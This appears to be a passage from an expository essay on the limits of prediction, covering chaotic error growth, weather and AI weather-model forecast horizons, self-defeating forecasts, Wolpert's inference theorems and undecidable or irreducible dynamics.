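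Suppose a forecast stops being useful when its error reaches some tolerance Δ. Setting *δ*(*t*) equal to Δ and solving for the time gives the *prediction horizon*:

*T* ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/*δ*₀).

Because of the logarithm, each tenfold gain in accuracy adds the same time to the forecast, ln 10/λ, or about 2.3/λ. Improving the accuracy from a millimetre to a tenth of a millimetre extends the forecast by as much as improving it from a billionth of a millimetre to a ten-billionth.

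Bernoulli's shift, which doubles a number and drops any whole part, is the simplest case. Errors double at each step, so λ is ln 2 and making the starting value ten times more accurate extends the forecast by 3.3 steps. An ordinary computer stores about 53 binary digits of a number, and the shift removes one per step, so after about 53 steps none of the starting data is left. Shukla tested the formula on Lorenz's three equations with 600 starting points, using pairs of solutions that began 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁹ apart. Each hundredfold reduction in the starting gap delayed the failure of the forecast by the same amount. For these equations λ is about 0.9, so the delay is about 5 units of time.

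The rate at which errors grow, λ, differs enormously between chaotic systems, and in some it is low enough to allow useful forecasts far ahead. The planets' motion is chaotic, but Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989 that errors in the orbits of the inner planets take about five million years to grow by a factor of e, or 2.7. Astronomers can therefore forecast these orbits for tens of millions of years.

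### Pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates how far ahead an idealised game can be predicted, as part of an argument that chaos limits any intelligence. In this game, three disks of radius *R* stand at the corners of a triangle, with gaps of length *L* between them. The ball rolls without friction and bounces without losing speed.

Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that misses the disk's centre by a distance *b*. It hits the disk at a point where *b* = *R* sin *θ*, with *θ* the angle between its path and a line from the centre to that point. A small error d*b* changes this angle by at least d*b*/*R*. The ball leaves at the same angle on the other side, so the error in its direction is twice as large. By the time it has travelled a distance *L* to the next disk, the error in its position is at least

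(2*L*/*R*) d*b*.

With *R* = 2 centimetres and *L* = 5 centimetres, each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres after 12 bounces. That is about 2.4 centimetres, enough to turn a direct hit on the next disk into a miss.

Heninger concludes that nobody could ever predict more than 12 bounces, because quantum mechanics makes it impossible to fix the ball's position more finely than the width of an atom. The growth calculation is sound, but this last claim is wrong for an object as heavy as a pinball. The following estimate is not Heninger's. The uncertainty principle requires

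Δ*x* Δ*v* ≥ *ħ*/2*m*,

where Δ*x* and Δ*v* are the uncertainties in the position and velocity of the ball's centre of mass, *m* is its mass and *ħ* is the constant in the Schrödinger equation. For an 80-gram ball fixed to within an atom's width, the velocity need only be uncertain by about 7 × 10⁻²⁴ metres per second. In the tenth of a second between bounces, that would shift the ball by less than 10⁻²⁴ metres.

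There is therefore room to fix the position much more finely. The best compromise is to make Δ*x* about as large as the drift that the velocity uncertainty causes in the time *τ* between bounces:

Δ*x* ≈ √(*ħτ*/*m*) ≈ 10⁻¹⁷ metres.

The quantum uncertainty in the ball's position is about ten million times smaller than an atom. Multiplied by five at each bounce, it grows to between two and three centimetres after 22 bounces. Heninger's conclusion still holds, but the quantum limit is about 22 bounces instead of 12. Heat, air and imperfect surfaces would ruin a real forecast sooner. Someone who could place the ball to within a thousandth of a millimetre could predict about six bounces. Improving that accuracy a hundred billion times, to the quantum limit, would add only 16 more.

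Treating the ball as a quantum object doesn't make it easier to predict. Heninger explains that its wave function spreads at the same rate as the classical error, until the ball has some chance of being almost anywhere on the table. Nobody could then predict where it will be, even if its path is deterministic, as in Bohmian mechanics. Chaos can therefore amplify a single object's quantum uncertainty until it visibly affects where the object goes.

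Outside influences also limit prediction, so an exact forecast would need exact data about everything else as well. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) recounts the physicist Michael Berry's estimate that the gravity of one electron at the edge of the observable universe would make a box of gas unpredictable after about fifty collisions per molecule. Errors grow as they do in pinball. A molecule of air travels several hundred times its own radius between collisions, so each collision multiplies errors by several hundred, and fifty collisions multiply them by more than 10¹⁰⁰. At ordinary pressure, fifty collisions take less than a hundred-millionth of a second. For ideal billiard balls, the gravity of people standing near the table would spoil a forecast after six or seven collisions.

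### How little extra accuracy buys

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) tests the horizon on a rule that squares a number and subtracts 1.9:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ² − 1.9.

Starting from 0.5, the next values are −1.65, 0.8225 and about −1.2235. The paper treats *x* as a position in metres and each step as one second, and compares this sequence with one that starts from a slightly different value. With a starting error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the forecast lasts 49 steps before it is wrong by more than half. Making the starting error a million times smaller extends this to 74 steps.

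These numbers fit the formula well. Six tenfold gains in precision added 25 steps, or about 4.2 each, which corresponds to a λ of 0.55. Another 19 tenfold gains, which would reduce the error to 10⁻³⁵ metres, should then extend the horizon to about 153 steps. The paper's own calculation for that error gives 154 steps, or 3.14 times the original horizon. This error is close to the Planck length, which the paper takes as the smallest measurable distance.

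For three bodies moving under gravity, the paper also gives a horizon of 1,865 seconds when the error in the data is 10⁻¹⁰ metres and 10,394 seconds when it is 10⁻³⁵ metres. Data 10²⁵ times as accurate thus make the horizon 5.6 times as long. Each tenfold improvement in accuracy added about 340 seconds on average, but the increases need not be equal over so short a run, because errors grow mostly when bodies pass close to one another and λ is only the long-run average of their growth rate. In Shukla's example with masses of 3, 4 and 5, exponential growth stops once the lightest body has escaped.

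### The record of weather forecasts

Weather is the chaotic system that people have tried hardest to predict. Forecasters have used computers to solve the equations of the atmosphere since the 1950s. They start from an *analysis*, an estimate of the present state that combines observations with a recent forecast. Because the analysis is never exact, they also run an *ensemble* of many forecasts from slightly different starting states to see how quickly the results diverge.

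The anomaly correlation, a common measure of forecast skill, compares how the forecast differs from normal weather for the date with how the actual weather differs from it. A perfect forecast scores 1, and meteorologists often treat 0.6 as the lowest useful score. In a 2015 review, Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet found that forecasts three to ten days ahead had improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast was about as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. By 2019, according to Penn State, reliable forecasts of daily weather in the mid-latitudes reached nine or ten days ahead.

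Zhang, Sun and colleagues estimated in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019) that mid-latitude weather can be predicted at most about 15 days ahead. They used two of the most detailed global models of the time, a European one with a grid spacing of 9 kilometres and an American one with 3 kilometres. In the American experiments they ran the model twice from almost identical states and treated one run as the real weather. This removes errors in the model, leaving only the growth of the starting error. Even with a nearly perfect model, cutting today's starting error to a tenth would extend forecasts by at most about five days. If the horizon formula applied throughout, forecasters would have to cut the starting error by more than a third every decade to gain one day per decade.

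Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh questioned the method and the experiments, and Zhang's co-authors defended them in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020). Similar experiments have given somewhat longer limits, including 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. The limit depends partly on how large an error one accepts.

### Lorenz's argument for a finite limit

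Lorenz argued in 1969 that the horizon formula fails for the atmosphere. The formula implies that forecasters could always gain a few more days by making their data ten times as accurate, but weather involves motion on many scales, and errors grow faster on the smaller ones. A gust changes within seconds, a thunderstorm within an hour and a large storm system over several days. Better data remove the errors on large scales first. The remaining errors are in smaller eddies, where they grow quickly and then spread to larger ones.

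A simplified version of the argument shows why the total time can be finite. In three-dimensional turbulence, an eddy of size *ℓ* typically takes a time proportional to *ℓ*^(2/3) to turn over. Suppose an error in eddies of one size takes about one turnover time to spoil the forecast of eddies twice as large. If the largest eddies have a turnover time *τ*, those half as large have a turnover time of 0.63*τ*, those a quarter as large 0.40*τ*, and so on. The total time for an error to climb from the smallest eddies to the largest is

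*T* = *τ*(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) ≈ 2.7*τ*,

even if the error starts in eddies of no size at all. If *τ* were five days, perfect data on all eddies down to an eighth of the largest size would give a forecast of 11.4 days. Perfect data on everything smaller would add only about two more.

This depends on how energy is divided among the scales. In the atmosphere, the turbulence law applies roughly to motions smaller than about 400 kilometres. On larger scales, energy drops more steeply as eddies get smaller, so turnover times are about the same at every size. If that were true at all scales, the terms in the sum would not shrink, and better data could keep extending the forecast. The finite limit therefore comes from the smaller motions and depends on how strongly they affect the larger ones. Lorenz's 1969 model left out important processes, including the one that powers mid-latitude storms,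 as he later acknowledged.

More realistic simulations support his conclusion. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), ran a physics-based model called ICON with starting errors from 100 down to 0.1 per cent of today's. The horizon lengthened steadily as the errors shrank to about 10 per cent, as the formula predicts. Below that, smaller errors grew faster, the gains shrank, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. In simulations of this kind, tiny errors first grow in rain clouds, where they change the whole pattern of cloud within 6 to 12 hours. Waves then carry the differences outwards, and after about two weeks they affect even the largest weather patterns.

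### Spontaneous stochasticity

Lorenz's argument leads to a stranger possibility in turbulence, which physicists call *spontaneous stochasticity*. Consider two specks of dust a distance *r* apart in a turbulent fluid. Larger eddies pull them apart faster, and in suitable units the gap grows as

*r*′ = *r*^(1/3).

If the gap is *r*₀ at the start, the solution is

*r*(*t*) = (*r*₀^(2/3) + 2*t*/3)^(3/2).

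At *t* = 3, specks that started 0.001 apart are 2.85 apart, and specks that started a millionth apart are 2.83 apart. As the starting gap *r*₀ shrinks to zero, the gap at *t* = 3 approaches 2.83, not zero. In ordinary chaos the later gap is *r*₀e^(λ*t*), so starting the specks closer together can make it as small as one likes at any fixed time.

If *r*₀ is exactly zero, the equation also allows the specks to stay together forever, or to stay together for any length of time and then separate. The equation fails the Lipschitz condition for the same reason as Norton's dome. Viscosity makes a real fluid's flow smooth on the smallest scales, so there the gap grows exponentially and each starting state has only one future. But when physicists let the viscosity and the random disturbances in such a model shrink towards zero together, the result can approach a range of futures with definite probabilities.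 The limit is then random, even though the equations are deterministic at every step towards it if the disturbances are given.

Mathematicians have proved this for particles in some simplified random flows, but not for the full equations of fluids. Dmytro Bandak, Alexei Mailybaev, Gregory Eyink and Nigel Goldenfeld studied it in 2024 with a shell model, which replaces all the eddies of each size with a single variable. In their model, the random motion of molecules alone made the largest eddies unpredictable within a few of their turnover times. The probabilities of the different outcomes did not depend on the details of the noise, so they could be predicted even though individual flows could not.

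If real turbulence behaves like this, proving that the equations have only one solution would hardly help a forecaster. Because of viscosity, the horizon formula applies again to errors smaller than the smallest eddies, but in air those eddies are about a millimetre across and change in a fraction of a second. At that scale, each further tenfold gain in accuracy would add roughly a second to a forecast.

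### A longer limit from machine learning?

Since about 2022, AI models have changed weather forecasting. Most of them use a neural network instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. Engineers train the network on about 40 years of past weather to predict the atmosphere's state 6 to 24 hours ahead, then run it repeatedly to forecast further ahead. The training data usually come from ERA5, a European reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models have beaten the best physics-based ones at forecasts up to ten days ahead and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

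Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used Google DeepMind's model GraphCast to challenge the two-week limit. They ran a forecast from each of 732 starting times in 2020, compared it with the weather that followed, calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The final changes were about as large as the usual errors in an analysis, and they reduced the ten-day error in every case, by an average of 86 per cent. For a smaller set of 61 starting times, calculated at higher numerical precision, the forecasts kept an anomaly correlation of at least 0.6 for 27.5 days.

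Vonich and Hakim could not have made these forecasts in advance, because they needed to know the later weather to find the starting states. They argue that such states still matter, because if small errors destroyed all forecast skill within two weeks, no starting state in a model without small-scale motion should track the real atmosphere for a month. They suggest that small eddies may have only a weak effect on the large patterns.

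The main alternative explanation is that the changes made up for mistakes in GraphCast as well as errors in the starting data. When Vonich and Hakim used the same starting states in Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, the improvement peaked at 21 per cent on day four, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast that day. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which may explain some of the difference.

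Their later work makes the month-long result harder to interpret. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted GraphCast instead of the starting state to fit the later weather. This improved the ten-day forecasts by a similar amount, so one can't tell from a good fit whether the original fault was in the data or the model. In another experiment they adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The gap between the two models' improvements fell from 64 per cent to 10 per cent. This is a promising way to find better starting states, though it too requires knowledge of the later weather.

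### Whether AI models reproduce the growth of errors

A month-long fit would be stronger evidence about the atmosphere if AI models reproduced how small errors grow. Selz and Craig tested six of them with starting errors a thousandth the size of today's. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, errors grew at the same rate however small they were, which would imply that better data could extend forecasts without limit. GraphCast and some others showed faster early growth, but this growth had no connection with rain clouds. Most of it came from rounding errors in the graphics chips that ran the models, and for two models it disappeared on an ordinary processor.

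Chen and colleagues tested four newer models that produce ensembles. All four simulated the growth of errors realistically on large scales, but simulated the rapid early growth on small scales poorly. The evidence was clearest for NeuralGCM, which combines a neural network with ordinary fluid equations. Its errors at a scale of about 400 kilometres started very small and did not grow as expected. The other three models were a weaker test because their errors at that scale were already close to their maximum at the start. Both this study and Selz and Craig's main experiments used a single starting date, in June 2021.

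In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues argue that the absence of rapid error growth helps AI models forecast well. They trained networks on another set of Lorenz's equations, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables at widely spaced times forecast those variables about seven times as accurately as networks trained on the full data, and their errors grew much more slowly. The researchers conclude that these networks include the average effect of the fast variables but not the rapid growth of errors in those variables. Real training data likewise leave out most small and fast motion.

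Pangu-Weather, which has separate versions that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours, showed a similar pattern. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. In the one-hour version, small errors grew much faster, and forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Part of that drop may simply be because the one-hour version has to run 24 times for each day of the forecast, so its own mistakes have more chances to build up. Its designers intended it only to fill the gaps between longer steps. The experiments with Lorenz's equations are better evidence because the researchers could control exactly which data the networks received.

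An AI model can therefore forecast well for ten days and still be a poor guide to how much perfect observations would improve forecasts. Physics-based simulations are better evidence, and they suggest a limit of roughly two to three weeks for the details of daily weather. The evidence has to come from simulations because nobody can run the real atmosphere twice. Vonich and Hakim's result is a reason to take seriously a longer limit for large-scale patterns, but it does not show that anyone could forecast those patterns a month ahead.

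The best longer-range AI forecasts of 2026 are more limited in scope. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather and ignore fine detail. It performed comparably to the leading European physics-based ensemble, and did better on several measures five to six weeks ahead. AI models remain weak on some important events, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues point to their failure to forecast extremes unlike any in the training data.

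### What stays predictable

Some facts about a chaotic system remain predictable beyond the horizon. When the rule that squares a number and subtracts 1.9 starts at 0.5, every later value lies between −1.9 and 1.71. The path of Lorenz's three equations stays close to a fixed shape with two loops, although nobody can say which loop it will be on that far ahead. Three bodies under gravity keep the same total energy and momentum, even when their positions cannot be forecast.

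Long-run frequencies are often predictable too. If someone knows the starting number in Bernoulli's shift to within a thousandth, their forecast is spread evenly between 0 and 1 after about ten steps. Caprara and Vulpiani point out that a different starting uncertainty leads to the same even spread, but after more or fewer steps. The spread is therefore a property of the system, not of the observer's knowledge. It also determines how often events recur on average. In the baker's system, a point that starts in any chosen quarter of the square is next found there after four steps on average, counting points that are still there after one step. Shukla measured 3.998 steps. A forecaster can know such an average without being able to predict when the next return will happen, much as an engineer can estimate how often a river will flood.

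Climate is the statistics of weather, so forecasting it is a different task from forecasting a particular day. Nobody can say in January whether it will rain in London on 10 July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January, because the Sun will be higher. Changes in conditions can shift the statistics in a predictable way. If the rule subtracts 1.8 instead of 1.9, its values eventually lie between −1.8 and 1.44, and one can calculate this range without forecasting any individual value. Similarly, extra greenhouse gases warm the climate by changing the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and loses. The size of the warming depends on future emissions and on processes that models represent imperfectly, such as clouds.

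Some conditions change more slowly than weather but faster than climate. The temperature of the tropical Pacific, for example, changes over months and alters the chances of rain or drought in distant places. Forecasters can therefore say that a season will probably be wetter than usual, but not which days will be wet.

AI models can reproduce some of these statistics. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) tested eight leading models in long runs. Three stayed stable and produced realistic extreme events over ten years, although these tended to be too mild and too rare. The tests did not include climate change. A network trained on past weather may give the wrong averages for a warmer world even if it gives the right ones for the past. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that simple data-driven models with missing variables have failed to respond correctly to changed conditions.

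## Proofs that a predictor inside the world must sometimes fail

Laplace's demon stood outside the world it predicted, so its forecasts did not affect that world. A real predictor is part of the world, and its forecast is a physical event, such as a mark on paper or a current in a wire. If that event affects the outcome being forecast, it can make the forecast false. Philosophers and mathematicians have used this fact to prove that no predictor inside a world can foresee everything in it, even if the world is deterministic and the data are perfect.

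### The paradox of predictability

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a green light and a red one. When someone enters a forecast of which light will flash, the box flashes the other one. Anyone could build it from a switch and a few wires, and nothing in it is random. Every forecast entered is wrong, even though determinism seems to guarantee that a good enough predictor could get the answer right.

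Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, use equations to explain how both can be true. Let *P* be the forecast and *A* the box's action, with 0 for red and 1 for green, and let *U*₀ be the state of the world at the start. In a deterministic world, the starting state fixes both:

*P* = *g*(*U*₀) and *A* = *h*(*U*₀).

An observer outside the world makes a separate forecast, *P*\*, which is correct if *P*\* = *A*. This is always possible because *P*\* affects nothing. A predictor inside the world needs *P* = *A*, which is a third condition on two quantities the laws have already fixed, so it may not hold. The box makes *A* = 1 − *P*, so a correct forecast would have to satisfy *P* = 1 − *P*, and neither 0 nor 1 does.

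Suppose the predictor's designers made it print 0 whenever its calculation fails to settle on an answer. It prints 0, and the box flashes green. The outside observer could have foreseen both events, and so could the predictor. It could even keep a correct record that the light will be green, provided that the record never reaches the box. The contradiction arises only if the box can respond to the forecast, so Takács goes too far in concluding from the paradox that an omniscient predictor could not exist even in an abstract, Platonic sense.

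### People who avoid prediction

Scriven (1965) applied the idea to people in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, using a version in which nobody has to announce a forecast. He calls a person *contrapredictive* if she cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option she gets. Suppose she has all the predictor's data and enough time to work out what follows from it. If the data implied that she would choose a particular option, she would discover this and choose another. Scriven concluded that true data could not imply any particular choice, however much the predictor learned about her, as long as she learned it too.

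The argument fails if she is wrong about what the predictor knows. But secret information is hard to use without giving it away. Scriven's example is an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The driver can infer the agent's forecast from the refusal and may start to take more care. Scriven therefore advises predictors who have secret data to save it for when the gain is large.

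Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven's proof tacitly assumes the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to allow for the avoider's calculations, and the avoider has to repeat the predictor's. If each needs to do more calculation than the other, they can't both finish. If only the predictor finishes, the forecast is right. If the predictor doesn't finish, the avoider has only a guess to avoid, not a forecast. For every predictor there may be an avoider who can defeat it, but it doesn't follow that one avoider could defeat every predictor.

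This is a good reply to Scriven, but it doesn't help a predictor whose forecast is announced. Rummens and Cuypers require the predictor to commit to a forecast at a definite time before the action, after which the box needs almost no computing power to do the opposite. They also correct Scriven's claim that the data imply nothing. In a deterministic world, complete data do imply the choice, although the predictor can't state it without changing what happens. The paradox therefore rules out correct forecasts only when the person or device whose action is predicted receives the forecast, or can work it out in time, and reacts by making it false.

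Even an announced forecast can be right if people react to it gradually. Suppose a candidate would win 60 per cent of the vote if the published forecast were 50 per cent, and would lose a quarter of a percentage point for every point the forecast rose above 50. A forecast of 60 per cent would then produce a vote of 57.5 per cent, but a forecast of 58 per cent would be correct. The economist Herbert Simon showed in the 1950s that such a self-consistent forecast always exists if the vote changes continuously with the forecast. Rummens and Cuypers are therefore too pessimistic when they expect most such situations to have no solution.

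Scriven objected to Simon that voters' reaction to a published forecast may change abruptly at a certain figure. Suppose 54 per cent of voters would support a candidate if the forecast showed the candidate losing or level, but 8 per cent of all voters would withdraw their support if it showed the candidate winning. Any forecast above 50 per cent would then produce a vote of 46 per cent, and any forecast of 50 per cent or less would produce a vote of 54 per cent, so no published forecast could be correct.

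### Why an oracle could not collect its data in time

Ismael argues that even if determinism is true, and the present fixes the future, no machine inside the world could know everything that will happen. She calls such a machine a natural oracle, and she thinks it is impossible because only the *total* state of the world fixes the future. In Newton's physics, even a complete list of the events in some region doesn't fix what happens next, since something that isn't on the list could arrive and interfere. To fix the future, the list must end with "and there is nothing else", which no amount of further observation could establish.

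In special relativity, an observer can specify exactly which data are needed to predict an event, but cannot collect them all before it happens. Calculating what will happen here one second from now requires the current state of everything within one light-second, and light from the edge of that region takes a full second to arrive.

Ismael goes further and says that events too distant to have affected us yet are no more fixed, from here, than the future is. Many philosophers would disagree, but a forecaster doesn't need to settle the matter. Distant events hardly matter for a box in a sealed room. A predictor could know enough to say how the box will respond to each input, yet its announced forecast would still fail. Ismael's second point explains why. Every causal route to the light goes through the forecast, so no earlier information can bypass it.

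This interference is often negligible. Rummens and Cuypers point out that the gravity of an astronomer's computer acts on Jupiter, but far too weakly to spoil a calculation of Jupiter's orbit. Ismael expects much larger effects in elections and stock markets, where people act on one another's forecasts.

### Predicting oneself

A predictor can't avoid influencing its own future. In 1950 Karl Popper argued that a calculating machine could never fully predict itself, even in a world that obeyed classical physics. Part of his case was that a machine can't completely describe itself, because each new entry in the description changes the machine and adds something more to describe. The machine is like Tristram Shandy, the hero of Laurence Sterne's novel, who spends a year writing about the first day of his life and so falls further behind the longer he writes.

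Popper also used Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent system of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. He imagined asking a machine whether it could later answer a question of this type. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better machine could print an error message whenever it received a mathematical question, and anyone could predict that message. They think Popper was not fully satisfied with his own arguments. But the biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing Popper's later book *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, found it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future.

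Programmers can write a program that prints its own complete text, so a machine can contain a full description of its own design. But it can't always forecast its own next output before producing it. If it could, its designers could add an instruction to produce the opposite of whatever it forecast, and the forecast would be wrong, as with the box with two lights.

Ismael adds that some forecasts about oneself can't be wrong. If someone asks a machine which answer it is about to display, whatever it displays is correct. She compares this to making a decision. A person who decides to go for a walk usually makes the forecast "I will go for a walk" true, and doesn't discover the decision by studying the past. The physicist Seth Lloyd had suggested that people feel free because working out a decision in advance takes at least as much computation as making it. Ismael replies that computing speed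 doesn't matter, because a person who somehow got the answer early could still act against it.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use self-prediction to argue that nobody could reliably tell whether a highly intelligent AI will be safe. If a simple procedure could predict the results of the AI's deliberation, the AI could run the procedure on itself and know its conclusions before weighing the reasons. They think this is impossible, but offer that as an intuition, not a proof. The intuition is plausible for the details of a difficult choice but much less plausible for broad facts about it. For example, a host who hasn't decided what to cook already knows that they won't poison their guests.

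### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Popper also argued against theories that claim to foretell the course of history. As Mises Wire summarises his argument, the growth of knowledge influences history, and nobody can predict by rational methods how knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history. Popper defended the key second premise by pointing out that if people could say today what they will first know tomorrow, they would already know it today.

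The physicist David Deutsch developed the argument in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) and *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), extending it from politics to astronomy. Standard theory predicts that the Sun will swell into a red giant in about five billion years. But if people still exist then, the outcome may depend on whether they have learned to control stars and want to. Deutsch believes the laws of physics are deterministic, so he doesn't attribute this to chance. A simulation detailed enough to include a future physicist discovering a theory would contain the theory, so anyone who read the result would have discovered it early.

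That is true, but it limits forecasts less than it may seem to. People can predict that they will learn something without knowing what it will be. Halley, for example, could expect astronomers of the 1750s to find out whether his comet would return. Forecasters can also predict some effects of a discovery, such as cheaper batteries, without knowing how to design the battery. Most importantly, Popper's argument applies only to knowledge that the predictor lacks. A teacher can often predict what a class will discover in an experiment because she already knows the result. A superintelligence might foresee many human discoveries in the same way, but it could not foresee its own.

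### Two predictors in one world

In *Physical limits of inference* (2008), the physicist David Wolpert proved limits that don't depend on how a predictor works. He defines an *inference device* as anything that people can set up to address a question and that ends in a state meaning yes or no. It could be a computer making a forecast or a camera recording the past. The device can infer a fact if, for every yes-or-no question about that fact, some setup guarantees the right answer in every possible history.

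No device can infer everything, because if the question is whether its own answer will be no, both yes and no are wrong. Wolpert also proved that two devices can't both infer each other's answers, provided that setting up one doesn't restrict how the other can be set up. If device A is set up to answer "Will B answer yes?" and device B to answer "Will A answer no?", A is right only if the two answers are the same and B is right only if they differ, so exactly one of them is wrong in every possible history.

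Wolpert's theorem implies that a world can contain at most one predictor able to infer whatever any other predictor will answer. This holds whether or not the laws are deterministic, and faster computers or better data make no difference. Scriven had similarly concluded that omniscience is possible only if there is a single god. The theorem still allows A to infer everything about B if B can't do the same to A, and it allows both to forecast the weather.

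### What the demon would have to compute

An observer outside the world would avoid all these difficulties but would still have to calculate its predictions. Longley (2006), in *On the calculating power of Laplace's demon*, distinguishes three kinds of determinism. *Metaphysical* determinism is the standard kind, and it doesn't require that anyone could find out the future. *Logical* determinism means that someone could deduce a later state of the world from an earlier one, and *computational* determinism means that someone could compute it. The last two depend on which deductions and computations the demon can perform, and on how it receives the starting state.

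For example, a ball placed at rest on an ordinary rounded dome stays there if its distance from the top is exactly zero, and otherwise rolls off. Suppose the demon reads this distance one digit at a time from an endless string. Even if the first million digits are zero, a later one may not be, so the demon could never announce that the ball will stay, although the future is fixed. Only a demon that could take in infinitely many digits at once would know. Longley notes that most problems of this kind would become trivial if the universe turned out to have a finite, discrete structure instead of continuous quantities.

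In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards described a wave whose equation allows only one future. A computer can calculate the wave's starting shape to any accuracy, but no computer can do the same for its height at a certain later point. Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong later showed that the problem disappears if the wave's starting slope is also computable. The example is therefore weak evidence that real waves are uncomputable, but it proves that a future can be uniquely determined without being computable.

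### Undecidable motion

The mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. Suppose such a program, H, existed. A programmer could then write another program, D, that uses H to check whether a given program will stop when its input is its own text. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, just as the box does the opposite of a forecast, so H is wrong either way.

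In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore showed that this *undecidability* also affects simple mechanical motion. Turing's proof used an idealised computer with an endless tape of symbols and a head that reads and changes one symbol at a time before moving left or right. Moore encoded the tape in the position of a single point, in much the same way as the baker's system encodes a sequence of coin tosses:

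1. Take a point in a square. The binary digits of its distance from the left edge represent the tape to the right of the head, and those of its height represent the tape to the left.

2. One step of the baker's system moves the first digit of the distance to the front of the height. This is equivalent to moving the head one place to the right.

3. The baker's system never changes a digit. Moore's systems first replace a few digits near the head according to a fixed rule, which also determines whether the head moves left or right. Geometrically, each step cuts the square into a finite number of blocks, then stretches and moves them.

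4. If a certain block represents "stopped", the point enters that block if and only if the program stops.

Therefore, no general method can determine from the exact starting position whether the point will ever enter the block. Moore showed that a particle moving in three dimensions under suitable forces can behave in the same way. This limit is stronger than chaos, because better data always extend the forecast for a chaotic system, but here even perfect data are not enough to settle every case.

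The proof applies only to questions about an unlimited future. A computer can find out whether the point enters the block within a million steps by running the system for that many steps. The proof shows that no single method works for every starting position, but it doesn't identify a particular position that nobody can ever understand.

Moore's particle is also physically unrealistic. To encode 1,000 symbols in one coordinate, someone would have to place the point to within about 10⁻³⁰¹ of the square's width. A position within a metre, accurate to 10⁻³⁵ metres, holds only about 116 binary digits. Mark Braverman, Alexander Grigo and Cristóbal Rojas proved in 2012 that even a small amount of random noise can remove the undecidability and make a system's long-run statistics computable. Ordinary computers resist noise much better, but their memory is finite, so they must eventually stop or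 repeat a state. In principle, someone could always determine which a given machine will do. In practice this may be infeasible, because even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states.

### Answers without a shortcut

*Computational irreducibility*, a term the physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced in the 1980s, is a weaker limit. A system is irreducible if nobody can find its state after many steps with much less work than going through the steps. Going through them still gives the answer reliably, but slowly.

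Irreducibility is different from chaos too. The junior apprentice's law for the fish in the pond is chaotic, but it has a shortcut. If the starting value is *r*₀ = sin²*θ*, the value after *t* weeks is

*r*ₜ = sin²(2ᵗ*θ*).

A forecaster can use this to calculate week 1,000 without calculating the 999 weeks before it, but needs a value of *θ* accurate to about 300 decimal places.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that some problems can't be solved faster than a certain rate by any program. Proving this about a particular natural system is much harder. Wolfram's case that irreducibility is common is based largely on experiments with simple programs for which he found no shortcut. Failure to find a shortcut is only modest evidence that none exists. An irreducible system may also still have features that are easy to forecast, such as its average behaviour.

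Irreducibility also doesn't prevent a faster machine from predicting a slower one. A predictor that can simulate a device a million times faster than the device runs can calculate in one second what the device will do over the next eleven and a half days. It needs the device's exact state and inputs, but no shortcut.

### Approximate forecasts of simpler systems

Most useful forecasts cover a limited time, allow some error and concern something simpler than the forecaster. Undecidability does not apply to a question with a deadline, and a fast enough computer can simulate an irreducible process before it finishes. Allowing rough answers doesn't resolve the paradox of predictability, however. The box can defeat a forecast that it will "probably" flash green as easily as a confident one, if it is designed to treat both alike. A forecaster can avoid the problem by keeping the forecast secret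 or by forecasting things that don't react to it.

A forecaster must also know how far to trust its own forecasts. Ganguly (2025) argues in *Dual Computational Horizons* that no algorithmic agent can calculate its own maximum prediction horizon for every chaotic environment. The paper only sketches a proof, relating the problem to Turing's halting problem without showing in detail how one reduces to the other. A simpler example makes the conclusion plausible. An environment could run a known program in a perfectly regular way and become chaotic if the program ever stops. An agent that could always calculate how long its forecasts of such environments would stay accurate could also determine whether any program stops.

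The proofs rule out a guarantee that covers every case. Weather forecasters can't prove how far ahead their forecasts will always be reliable, but they can get a good estimate for similar conditions by comparing thousands of past forecasts with the weather that followed. An agent could estimate the reliability of its own predictions in the same way, with the usual risk that the future will differ from the past.

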